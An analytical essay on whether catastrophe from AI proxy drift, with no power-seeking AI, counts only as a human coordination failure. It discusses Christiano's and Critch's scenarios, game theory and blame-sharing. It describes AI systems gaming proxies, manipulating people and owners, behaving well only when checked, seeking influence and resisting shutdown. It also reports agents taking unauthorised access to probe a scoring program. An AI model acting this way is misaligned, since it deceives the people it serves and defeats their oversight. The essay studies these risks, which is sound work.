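# Whether Catastrophe From AI Proxy Drift, With No Power-Seeking AI, Is Only a Human Coordination Failure

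## The proxy-drift story and the claim that it is only a coordination failure

Proxy drift is the gap between what an organisation or machine measures and what people want from it, which grows as the measure is pursued harder. The measure is a proxy for what people want, as reported crime is for safety, profit is for value to customers, and a survey answer is for a good life. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI think that proxy drift could end in catastrophe in an economy where AI systems do most of the work, even if no AI system ever tried to take power. A common reply is that people in such a world would still hold every office, share and vote, so they could stop whenever they liked. On this view, if they didn't stop, the fault would lie in their failure to act together and hardly in the AI. Anyone who accepts this reply will probably want to work on treaties and regulation,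 while anyone who rejects it has more reason to work on the AI systems themselves.

### Goodhart's law

The pattern is much older than AI. Economists call it Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its usual short form, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An online explainer, *What is Goodhart's law?*, gives the example of IBM, which used to pay its programmers by the line of code. This rewarded bloated programs and punished simple ones, and the quality of the work fell. The number of lines was probably a fair sign of how much a programmer had done before IBM started paying for it, but not afterward.

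According to the same explainer, Scott Garrabrant distinguishes four forms of the law, including a regressional form in which nobody games the proxy. Suppose a coach picks basketball players purely by height, which is only loosely correlated with skill. We can write the proxy (P) as the goal (G) plus a difference (D), so P = G + D. Selecting for high P tends to select for high D as well as high G, so the coach ends up with very tall players who are worse than some slightly shorter people he turned away. If G and D are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the amount by which P exceeds its average comes from D.

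This is a fairly mild failure. The gap between height and skill widens as the coach gets pickier, but his team also keeps getting better. The IBM case is worse because pressure on the measure made what it was supposed to track decline. The AI catastrophe people fear would require this worse kind of failure, which we can't infer just from the fact that every proxy is imperfect.

### Goodhart's law across a whole society

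In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) described what might happen if machine learning put this kind of pressure on everything at once. Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want), offered his account as more realistic than the familiar picture of one malicious machine overwhelming humanity. Part I compares convincing Bob to vote for Alice with helping him figure out whether voting for her would bring about the kind of society he wants. Someone trying to convince Bob can test many messages and keep the ones that work, but this method doesn't work for helping him because no quick result shows whether the help was any good.

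Machine learning widens the asymmetry because, as Christiano describes it, it mostly consists of trying things and doing more of what worked, or predicting what will work and then doing that. Both methods need a result that can be scored. A commenter on the post objected that human organisations already chase what they can count, and asked why AI should make this worse rather than better. Christiano replied that he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, and agreed that AI is not necessarily better at pursuing easily measured goals than other goals.

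In the story itself, firms, police forces and legislatures put such systems to work on proxies, and for a while this goes well. Then the proxies come apart from what they stood for:

- Companies pursue profit, which eventually comes mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
- Law enforcement drives down complaints and raises the reported sense of security, in the end by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints.
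- Legislators get laws that seem to address real problems, while citizens become less and less able to perceive what the problems are.
- Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to affect the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have.

The investors illustrate the dispute most clearly. They keep formal control, which is the recognised right to decide, but lose effective control, which is the ability to change what happens by deciding differently while knowing what they are choosing.

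At first, people succeed in fixing these problems by replacing bad proxies with better ones and forbidding the worst abuses. But as the system becomes more complicated, the repairs become too hard for human reasoning, and people hand them to other systems that also learn by trial and error and pursue something easy to measure. Christiano expects no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of the public vaguely senses that they have, and pushes for reforms that mostly fail to address the problem. Some states do slow down, and then fall behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion stays divided for respectable reasons, because people are getting richer and the problems don't look very different from ordinary corporate lobbying. Human control becomes less and less effective, until people have no real ability to influence where their society is going.

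None of this requires machines to visibly hurt anyone. In the discussion under the post, Christiano suggested that developers could probably train systems to take only actions whose predicted results, shown on video, people would rate as acceptable. He worried that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and that recognizing the problem would by then require understanding facts about the situation that are beyond human comprehension.

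Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, pointed out that the AI systems of Part I do not directly cause human extinction, so the story amounts to an existential risk only if the bad state becomes permanent. This is called lock-in, a state that people can no longer reverse even if they want to. Clarke also found it unclear how bad the locked-in world would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a similar endpoint, permanent disempowerment, in which humans might remain numerous and materially prosperous, and even keep formal authority, while having no meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. Permanent disempowerment requires both the loss of influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means to restore it, so a society that has drifted badly but could still recover does not qualify.

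*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a 2019 essay, challenges the story by arguing that people notice when a powerful new optimiser produces nonsense and go back to using their judgement. Its example is George Dantzig, who invented a practical method for solving large optimisation problems in the late 1940s. Dantzig had a computer work out his ideal diet and planned to follow it. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

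This seems a good precedent for the early part of Christiano's story, where people catch bad proxies and correct them, but a much weaker one for the later part. Dantzig could see at a glance that the answer was absurd, he would have had to drink the vinegar himself, and he had no rival who would get ahead of him by following the machine's advice. Without rivals, Christiano's states could slow down without falling behind, but their citizens might still be looking at videos that seem fine. Much of the disagreement is over whether the story is about rivalry or about understanding.

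### Supposing that no AI seeks power

Part II of *What failure looks like* describes a scenario in which training produces AI systems that seek influence. These systems score well because performing well is a good way to gain influence. They make themselves useful until people could no longer recover if many of them failed at once, and then they stop behaving as intended.

An influence-seeking or power-seeking AI is a system that acts to gain or keep power over outcomes, including by resisting correction. The claim that catastrophe could only be a coordination failure depends on excluding such systems. Suppose that no AI system seeks power and that humans keep every formal position. They sit on the boards, own the shares, command the armies, pass the laws and vote. If the people entitled to shut a system down decide to do so, it does not try to stop them.

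This is a supposition, not a forecast. Christiano himself thought it very plausible that influence-seeking behaviour would emerge by default, and he later came to see power-seeking by misaligned systems as the main way the problem of Part I would become permanent. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Clarke's essay, gave a reason to expect power-seeking. Systems that plan far ahead on open-ended problems can bring large economic, political or military gains, so people have a strong incentive to build them, and she expected such systems to converge eventually on extremely malicious strategies. The supposition is still useful. If proxy drift could cause catastrophe even under these favourable conditions, then preventing AI takeovers would not be enough, and if it could not, much of the worry about drift is really worry about power-seeking.

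But the boundary can blur. Christiano saw no clean line between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that has stopped pursuing the proxy. Donald Hobson, another commenter on Clarke's essay, considered an AI in charge of law enforcement and found no sharp line between reducing lead pollution or running education programmes and rewiring people's brains until they obey the law. A system that pursues only its score may still grab access to whatever would raise it. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR concluded that when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

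Such an agent takes access that nobody gave it, and under the definition above that counts as seeking power whatever the purpose, even though the agent has no ambition to govern anything. The supposition that no AI seeks power is therefore more demanding than it first appears. It requires systems that optimize very hard for a measure but never use forbidden means to increase it, and it is unclear how often systems would do both.

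The supposition that no AI seeks power also requires changes to the original story. Extortion and theft by automated companies would have to be dropped or attributed to the humans in charge. Manipulation can stay as long as no system uses it to escape correction, and little of Part I remains without it. The hardest passage to classify is Christiano's claim that the combined effect of millions of optimisers opposes large-scale attempts at repair. The supposition excludes this if the systems themselves resist, but allows it if the resistance comes from shareholders who like the profits, officials whose figures look excellent and governments afraid of falling behind. In that case, the objection that humans are failing to coordinate starts to look quite strong.

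### Three claims in one phrase

A coordination failure is, roughly, an outcome that parties reach because they do not act jointly, even though every one of them would prefer another available outcome. The claim that drift without power-seeking is "just a coordination failure" can mean at least three things.

- **Necessity:** the catastrophe would require a coordination failure. Had people acted together, it would not have happened.
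- **Reduction:** a coordination failure would explain the catastrophe. Once we know why the parties did not act jointly, there is nothing important left to explain.
- **Remedy:** the way to prevent it is better coordination, such as treaties, regulation or agreements between firms, and better AI is beside the point.

Three claims are easily confused: that a coordination failure was necessary for the harm, that it explains the harm, and that coordination is the remedy. Imagine that every police department in a country uses an AI system to minimise reported crime, and that any department that dropped this target alone would lose its funding. Perhaps a joint agreement to drop it would have prevented the harm, in which case the coordination failure was necessary. It does not follow that the lack of an agreement explains the harm, because the departments would have needed no agreement if the system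 had prevented crime instead of reports. Even if competition for funding explains everything, it might be easier to build a system that pursues actual safety at the same price than to coordinate. The departments could then go on competing without doing much damage.

The writers in this dispute rarely sort themselves under these headings, so what follows is a matter of leanings.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, comes closest to saying that coordination failure is necessary for the catastrophe. He criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including those of Atoosa Kasirzadeh and of Jan Kulveit and colleagues, because they depict societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he expects conflict and collective action to change the path. He does not frame this in terms of coordination, but if he is right, the catastrophe can only happen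 if collective action fails. His criticism fits Christiano's story less well, since people in it do resist, though badly. Christiano leans towards thinking coordination failure is not necessary, because in his account fixing the problems becomes too hard for human reasoning, even for a united humanity.

Andrew Critch leans towards the view that such a catastrophe is only a coordination failure. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single human or automated agency is the cause, including one about a "production web" of automated companies, and he attributes the outcome to a failure of bargaining. Clarke leans against this view because short-term incentives and collective action make up only one of the five mechanisms by which he thinks the world of Part I could become permanent.

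As a remedy, Critch would have additional researchers work on bargaining and cooperation before working on making individual systems do what their owners want. Christiano presents his story as what happens if people fail to solve alignment, and he told a commenter that overcoming the bias towards easily measured goals does, in some real sense, require solving alignment.

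## What would make the catastrophe a coordination failure

People use the term "coordination failure" for several kinds of situation in which a group reaches an outcome that none of its members wanted. Sometimes the group needs a rule with penalties, and sometimes a credible announcement is enough. Some disasters that look like coordination failures would have happened even if one person had been in charge of everything.

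### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

The best-known kind is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells and makes them the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences for possessing firearms. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess, although both would have preferred that neither did.

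A prisoner's dilemma is any situation with payoffs in the order T > R > P > S. For the two robbers, T is the payoff for confessing while the other stays silent, R is what each gets if both stay silent, P is what each gets if both confess, and S is the payoff for staying silent while the other confesses. Both confessing is an equilibrium, which means that neither robber could do better by changing only their own choice.

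The assurance game, or stag hunt, looks similar but has a different structure. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, but either can catch a hare alone. Say that a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and waiting alone for the stag is worth nothing. Now R is greater than T, so a hunter who is sure of his partner has no reason to leave. There is one equilibrium where both wait for the stag and another where both catch hares, and both hunters prefer the first. They may still end up with hares because neither is sure of the other, and this can be reasonable. A hunter who thinks his partner is equally likely to stay or leave expects 2 from waiting and 3 from the hare.

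Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, distinguished these two kinds of problem. In one, the better set of choices holds by itself once everyone confidently expects it. The other needs coercion, an enforceable contract, someone who decides for everybody, or a way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's. His opening example could belong to either kind. In 1969 *Newsweek* quoted an ice hockey player who thought it was foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. He said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Some players believed that a helmet made them play worse, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma, because a player without one would have an advantage even if everyone else wore one. Others feared ridicule, which is closer to an assurance game, because nobody would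 be ridiculed for wearing a helmet if the whole league wore them.

Whether firms can agree to keep people checking their AI systems' decisions depends on their incentives. If every firm would happily keep the checks as long as it was sure its rivals would too, a public commitment by the largest firms might be enough. This is a stag hunt, in which the second hunter does best by following the first. But if each firm would gain by dropping the checks even when it was certain that its rivals were keeping theirs, a commitment with no penalty behind it probably wouldn't last. Going first wouldn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer with the later harvest expects no help once the first harvest is in, so he gives none, and both lose their harvests.

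According to *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, repeated dealings, reputations and enforceable contracts can make an apparent prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. It may therefore be hard to tell which game a group of rivals is playing.

### The commons

Most writing on proxy drift involves many firms and governments, and the usual model of their situation is the tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. Several herders share an open pasture. Each extra cow brings its owner income, but all the herders share the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding cows until they ruin the pasture.

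In *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) discusses common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and the global atmosphere. It is hard to keep people out of them, and what one person takes is no longer there for others. Human oversight of an economy doesn't fit this definition exactly, because a firm that drops its checks takes nothing that its rivals wanted to use. Oversight is more like clean air, which everyone enjoys and nobody wants to pay for. But the incentive is much the same, since the firm keeps all of the savings and bears only part of the harm.

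People may fail to act on a danger even if they all see it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group won't act for their common interest without coercion or some separate reward for those who help, even when they agree unanimously about the common good and how to achieve it. Each member would give up more by contributing than they would personally get back. Olson thought members of small groups may contribute voluntarily, but usually less than would be best for the group.

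Ostrom spent much of her career collecting evidence that people often escape such traps. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, she pointed out that prosecutors keep prisoners apart on purpose, but people who share a fishery can talk and change the rules. Whether they are trapped therefore has to be determined case by case. In laboratory experiments, isolated and anonymous people took too much from a shared resource. Letting them talk reduced the overuse, although game theory predicted it would make no difference. Her colleagues' comparisons of field studies found that 33 of 44 groups of inshore fishers had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and that 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well.

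This is fairly good evidence against treating the tragedy as inevitable, but the team had to screen more than 500 case studies to find a small set with enough detail, so the sample may not be typical. Ostrom also found that the pessimistic predictions hold up well when people don't know one another and can't communicate. Her fishers could probably see the catch shrinking, which is a large advantage over people whose figures all look excellent. A group that shares a commons has a coordination problem, but we need to know more about the group before predicting that it will fail to coordinate.

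### Twenty firms that review their AI

Suppose that 20 firms use AI systems to make business decisions, and that each firm pays people to review these decisions before they take effect. A firm that drops human review saves $5 million. Its AI system then pursues its proxy unchecked, perhaps by misleading customers until they distrust the whole industry, and this costs each of the 20 firms $1 million, including the firm responsible.

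| Firms that drop review | Payoff to a firm that keeps it | Payoff to a firm that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | n/a |
| 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 10 | −10 | −5 |
| 14 | −14 | −9 |
| 20 | n/a | −15 |

A firm that drops review is better off by 4 whatever the other firms do, because it saves 5 and bears only 1 of the 20 in losses that its decision causes the industry. Every firm can work this out, so they all drop review, and each ends up with 5 − 20 = −15 instead of the 0 it would have had if they had all kept it.

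Schelling extended the prisoner's dilemma to many people in roughly this form. His definition includes a number k, the size of the smallest group that gains by holding back even if nobody else does. In the example, k is 6. If five firms keep review and 15 drop it, the five get −15 each, the same as if all 20 drop it. If six keep it, they gain slightly, getting −14 each, and the 14 firms that drop it gain much more, getting −9 each.

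A second group of six could then form among the remaining 14, and a third after that, with each firm gaining 1 from its group's decision. The 18 firms keeping review would then get −2 each, while the other two would get 3 each. Those two have no reason to join, even as a pair, because they would then get 0 each. Schelling noticed the general problem that a restrained coalition can grow so large that the people outside it no longer have any reason to form one of their own. An agreement that every firm keeps review only if all 20 do would avoid this problem, provided the others really would drop review in response to a holdout, because the holdout would then get −15 instead of 3.

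Concentrated ownership can also remove the coordination problem. Someone who owns six of the firms saves 5 by dropping review at one of them but loses 6 across all six, so they keep review whatever the other owners do. If three people owned all 20 firms, with at least six each, they would keep review without a treaty. This fits Olson's view that small groups behave differently, though the condition here is that whoever decides bears more than a quarter of the damage (more than 5 out of 20). A handful of companies may develop the most advanced AI and still bear far less than a quarter of the harm it does, because most of that harm falls on everyone else.

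### The single-owner test

Now suppose one person buys all 20 firms. If the disaster would still happen, it isn't a coordination failure, because the owner has nobody to coordinate with.

A well-informed owner of all 20 firms would keep review, because dropping it at any one firm would save her 5 but cost her 20 across all of them. So when 20 separate, well-informed owners drop review, the result is a coordination failure.

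But suppose she wrongly believes that each unreviewed AI system costs each firm only 0.1. Then dropping review at one firm seems to save 5 and cost 2. She drops it everywhere, expects 3 per firm, and gets −15. The outcome is as bad as before, but her error caused it, and no treaty could have prevented it because there was no other party to sign one. Olson allowed for such cases when he noted that some organisations fail their members out of ignorance and others serve only their leaders' ends.

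More generally, if the damage to each firm is d, a separate firm drops review when d is less than 5, and a single owner drops it when 20d is less than 5, or d is less than 0.25. The example is therefore a coordination problem only when d is between 0.25 and 5. If d is lower, dropping review is best for everyone, and if d is higher, even a purely self-interested firm would keep review.

The value of d depends largely on how good the AI systems are. If they reliably did what their owners wanted, d might be 0.1, and the owner who dropped review everywhere would have been right to drop it. Her mistake was overestimating her AI systems. Proxy drift makes this mistake easy, because the reports she receives may consist of the same figures the systems are improving. A whole society could presumably make the same mistake, just as societies have made other mistakes without AI.

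Error and disunity can also occur together. Suppose 20 separate owners all believe that d is 0.1. If they met, they would agree to drop review, since each would expect to gain 3. If they learned that d is really 1 but could not make agreements, they would still drop it. To avoid this outcome, they would need both the correct value of d and a way to make agreements.

The single-owner test also depends on whom we count as a party. Suppose each firm that drops review does the same total damage of 20, but 16 falls on the public and only 4 on the firms, or 0.2 each. If all 20 firms drop review, each gets 5 − 4 = 1. The firms gain 20 in total, so a well-informed owner of the whole industry would drop review too, although the public loses 320.

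The firms got what they wanted, so this isn't a coordination failure among them. It might be one for society as a whole, because the public could pay the firms more than 20 to keep review and still be far better off. If no such deal was available, "conflict" seems more accurate, because the firms wouldn't give up their gains for nothing. Schelling similarly warned that the people who manage to organise themselves may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or companies forming a monopoly, so their solution may harm others.

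The claim about proxy drift concerns all of humanity, so everyone has to count as a party. In the worst versions of the story, shareholders and officials eventually lose effective control along with everyone else, and they would presumably prefer that this hadn't happened. But many of them do well in the earlier stages, so it is less obvious that those stages are a coordination failure.

### Why needing a coordination failure proves little

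The claim that the catastrophe requires a coordination failure now needs a condition. Joint action would have prevented the harm if people had also seen the danger in time. Without this condition, the claim may be false, as it is for the misinformed owner, who acted with perfect unity.

The claim is probably true if humanity can act jointly and sees the danger, but it is weak, because under the same condition humanity could also prevent a takeover by power-seeking AI by not building such AI. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that AI takeover is "just" a coordination failure and that the design of the AI doesn't matter. Nuclear war between well-informed governments would also need a coordination failure. So the fact that a catastrophe from proxy drift would need one doesn't tell us much about proxy drift in particular.

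Courts have long dealt with this problem. To decide whether a careless driver caused an injury, a court usually begins by asking whether the injury would have happened without the carelessness, a test called but-for causation. But too many things pass this test. The injury wouldn't have happened if the victim had stayed at home that day, or if nobody had built the road. Courts therefore also look for a close enough connection between the conduct and the harm, often by asking whether the harm was foreseeable.

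Philosophers who define causes by what would have happened without them face a similar problem. A house can't burn down without oxygen, but a fire investigator will blame the faulty wiring because the oxygen would have been there anyway. Someone who thinks rivalry between firms and states is as ordinary as oxygen will tend to blame the AI. But people do sometimes make and keep agreements, and someone who expects governments to do so will blame their failure to cooperate.

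The but-for test can also miss causes. In a standard legal example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, so neither fire is a but-for cause. Likewise, ignorance would have ruined the 20 misinformed owners even if they had been united, and disunity would have ruined them even if they had known the truth, so neither is a but-for cause of their ruin.

In one respect, the necessity claim may be more informative about proxy drift than about AI takeover. Once a power-seeking system is strong enough to resist correction, joint action comes too late. If no AI system resists, people might be able to correct course for much longer, perhaps decades, and failing to act together for that long would look worse than missing a single chance. But this argument depends on whether the opportunity to correct course stays open.

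The claim that a coordination failure would explain the catastrophe is stronger, and the 20-firm example can make it look more convincing than it is. The example assumes that each unreviewed system does damage of 1 to every firm. The firms' incentives explain what follows from that assumption, but not the damage itself. As with the police departments that minimised reported crime, better AI might have left the firms with no need for an agreement.

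### Dividing the blame

If there are two faults, the Shapley value is one way to divide the blame between them. In the discussion under his post on the "production web" of automated companies, Andrew Critch wrote that if humanity is on track to survive, this will be mostly because of technical progress on bargaining, cooperation and governance, and less because of progress on alignment. He suggested the Shapley value as a way to define "mostly because of". Critch was assigning credit for avoiding a catastrophe, but the same method can be used to assign blame for failing to avoid one.

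The Shapley value divides what a group achieves among its members. The members join one at a time, and each member's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose that either aligned AI (AI systems that do what their owners want) or joint human action would be enough to avert the catastrophe. If aligned AI is added first, it averts the catastrophe, and joint action then adds nothing. If joint action is added first, aligned AI adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each fix gets a share of one half.

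Now suppose aligned AI would always work, but joint action alone would work with probability 0.3. When joint action comes first, it adds 0.3 and aligned AI adds the remaining 0.7. When aligned AI comes first, it adds 1 and joint action adds 0. The averages are 0.15 for joint action and 0.85 for aligned AI. If we swap the two probabilities, the shares also swap.

| Assumption | Share of joint action | Share of aligned AI |
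|---|---|---|
| Either fix works alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aligned AI always works, joint action alone works with probability 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Joint action always works, aligned AI alone works with probability 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Neither works without the other | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shares come entirely from our assumptions about what each fix would do alone. Someone who says that the catastrophe would be 85% a coordination failure has already assumed that aligned AI wouldn't help much in a divided world. The shares are also equal both when either fix is enough and when both are needed, although these are very different situations for anyone deciding what to work on.

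A large share also does not mean that more work is worth doing. If companies were certain to produce aligned AI without any help, extra alignment research would add nothing, even if alignment's share were 0.85. Critch's case for working on bargaining partly relies on this reasoning. He thinks companies already have strong reasons to make their systems do what they want, and he said he would change his advice if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying. Paul Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's story are trying and failing, which suggests to him that alignment needs more work.

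### Two disputed counterfactuals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found Critch's production web quite similar to a later catastrophe story by Christiano. Critch's story puts more emphasis on a failure of human coordination, and Christiano's on a failure to make AI systems do what people intend. Shah thought the stories would no longer be very plausible if either failure were eliminated or even made significantly less bad.

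If Shah is right, we are in the first row of the table, and both failures are but-for causes. The necessity claim would be true, but so would the same claim about the AI. Shah guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment, but thought this mattered less than which topic a person found more interesting. His opinion about the causes rests on how plausible two stories seem, and he gave no model or historical evidence for it. Neither story strictly excludes power-seeking AI. In the production web, people eventually can't shut the companies down because the facilities are well defended.

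Whether the catastrophe is only a coordination failure therefore turns on two counterfactuals, and people disagree about both of them.

Whether joint action would have prevented the catastrophe, with AI systems no better than they were, depends partly on what counts as joint action. A united humanity could presumably stop using the systems altogether, and doing so early enough would almost certainly work, though at an enormous cost in lost wealth. It is much less clear that a united humanity could keep using them and repair the damage along the way, since in Christiano's original story the repairs become too hard for human reasoning. Two people who agree about all the facts could therefore give opposite answers to the question of blame, because one imagines a ban and might put the probability of success close to 1, while the other imagines careful regulation and might put it at 0.3 or lower.

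One test is whether aligned AI would have prevented the catastrophe if people had remained just as divided. Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy both thought the automated companies in Critch's story were plainly failing to do what their owners wanted. Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders couldn't compete just as hard and still spend the proceeds as the shareholders wished. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his version, each board tells its automated chief executive to consult the board less often because rival companies are moving faster, and each board wishes the others would stop. Christiano considers it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its board happy from one decision to the next while drifting from what the board really wants, whereas Critch attributes the drift to the boards' failure to reach a bargain.

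Christiano and Critch disagree partly about words, since they could classify the same company differently. But they also disagree about how much a company would have to give up to stay answerable to its owners. Christiano thinks it would have to give up very little. If he is right, competition alone wouldn't push aligned companies very far from what their owners want. Critch thinks companies that ignore human values could pull ahead quickly in the early years, when it matters most.

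## How competition removes human checks one at a time

Critch relies largely on a story to argue that companies would fall behind if they stayed answerable to their owners. In this story, the production web, people lose control of the economy even though each firm, at each step, does roughly what seems necessary in its own situation.

### The production web

The story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which read a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that they can let the software run their staff directly, including some of the conflict resolution. The story then goes as follows:

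1. The software replaces managers in nearly every industry, and sometimes chief executives. Firms that keep people in charge of most decisions begin to fall behind.
2. The most automated firms negotiate faster, and they trade more and more with one another. Together with factories whose robots can build almost anything, they form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years nearly all of their workers have left, with generous retirement packages.
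3. Goods become very cheap. Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would have used to audit them.
4. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. Antitrust law looks for harm to consumers, who are enjoying a wealth of cheap goods.
5. People finally agree that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the firms' facilities are everywhere, well defended and necessary for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

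Each firm's goal is roughly to maximise production. Critch adds that the real objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which developers tuned in the early days of the boom to yield productive business practices.

The defended facilities don't fit the assumption that no AI seeks power, but much of the story still holds without them. In one variant, governments demand detailed reports from the automated firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract these firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to relax their own rules or fall behind. When some citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. If the companies didn't resist, a government would face only the people who depend on them, and it might well back down for ordinary political reasons.

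The final stage of the production web story, in which the oxygen runs out, is harder to believe without power-seeking AI. If people knew the oxygen was running out and their machines would stop when told to, they would presumably tell them to stop. Without power-seeking AI, the story is therefore more convincing as an account of losing control of the economy than of extinction.

### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

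Critch wrote several versions of the story, all with the same ending. Firms automate management before engineering in one version and engineering before management in another. Sometimes they bypass the banks, and sometimes the banks automate themselves. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that involves many parties and tends to reach the same outcome regardless of which party carries out which step.

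His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process on course. If one firm declines to automate a step, it loses its customers to a firm that did, and shrinks.

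Repairing or closing one company may therefore achieve little. Critch suggests that it can be easier to persuade a whole group not to go to a restaurant than to persuade one member to stay away. He also gives an example in which two countries deter each other with systems that detect attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, officials monitor the systems but have public instructions to retaliate if a system reports an attack. A malfunction causes a catastrophic war in both versions, so having people monitor the systems makes no difference if they must act on whatever the systems report.

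The term describes a real pattern, but applying it to a particular process doesn't show how robust that process is. The walkers, for example, would turn back if the restaurant were on fire. The shared ending of the four production web stories isn't evidence of robustness either, since Critch wrote all four. One admirer of the post complained that the stories assume much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, when large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can object.

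### The automated chief executive

Vanessa Kosoy thought the AI systems in these stories were simply failing their owners, and Critch asked for a specific decision that showed this. Christiano asked Critch what an aligned chief executive would do as its company stopped benefiting humanity. Critch answered with the example of the automated chief executive.

At first the board holds regular reviews with the system, and its comments keep the system's decisions closer to what the board wants. But the reviews are slow, and the board comes to think they are making the company uncompetitive, so it tells the system to skip some of them, and later more. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting reviews, but neither the boards nor their automated executives manage to arrange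 it.

Critch calls this a bargaining failure. He wants the companies to reach an agreement, but he points to antitrust law as one reason they might never negotiate one. Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, replied that only a few powers would need to agree.

This version fits the supposition better than the original story because the system has only the authority the board gave it, and the board keeps the right to bring the reviews back. Each time the board waives a review, it weighs a small loss of control against a small loss of ground to its rivals, and losing ground seems more urgent.

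Under the single-owner test, one person owns all the companies and has no rivals to keep up with, so she can hold reviews as often as she thinks they are worth the delay. When separate owners waive more reviews than she would, the excess is fairly clearly a coordination failure. But how much harm the waivers do depends on what the systems do when nobody is checking them, and Christiano and Critch disagree about that.

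### Why would the proceeds stop reaching shareholders?

Christiano pointed out that a company whose systems were aligned with its owners would also automate fully, join the trading network and produce about as efficiently as any other. Competition explains why companies would produce and invest so much, but not why the proceeds would stop benefiting their shareholders. Firms succeed in the network by producing, whether they value production for its own sake or as a means to something else.

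He thought the same argument would apply to people trading with one another. People who produce more gain more influence, yet most of what they make eventually turns into things people want. He saw no reason for this to change if aligned machines took their place.

Christiano also questioned the story's ending, in which the machines supply themselves with electricity and build new factories while food and oxygen run short. If they were aligned with people who need to eat and breathe, we would expect them to put the same effort into food and oxygen. He concluded that the systems are very misaligned, because they could do something much better for their owners, know this and don't care.

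He made the same judgement about the automated chief executive, which keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board wants. He also considered a system plainly misaligned if it takes its owner's property and won't give it back on request, or if it behaves well only when someone can check. If only daily check-ins can prevent this, and they slow the system down, he would blame the system for needing them. He expected much the same behaviour if people made no progress on alignment and put the machine learning systems of 2021 in charge of companies.

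The objection is very strong against Critch's original production web story, because firms with opaque objectives left over from early training have an ordinary alignment problem regardless of what their rivals do. It is a little weaker against the automated chief executive, since the board told the system to stop consulting it and may have understood the consequences.

Another participant doubted that companies aim to serve their shareholders' interests even now. A company usually tries to raise its share price, and it can do so by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives, exploiting customers who also own shares, or ruining a competitor in the same shareholder's portfolio. The share price is a proxy for what shareholders want. This partly answers Christiano's question, because shareholders could receive the proceeds as money and still be worse off. But he could fairly reply that a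 system that pursues the share price at its owners' expense isn't aligned with them.

### Critch's replies

Critch defended his view that alignment is a matter of degree by arguing that a number very close to 1 is not safe to treat as 1. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero (about 10⁻⁴⁴). In his account, the companies start out highly aligned and slip gradually. They manage to bargain over simple objectives, such as producing more, but not over complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values.

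The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if small errors multiply and nobody corrects them. Regular reviews can correct them. So the reply works best when the boards have already waived the reviews, and it does little to show that they would have to waive them.

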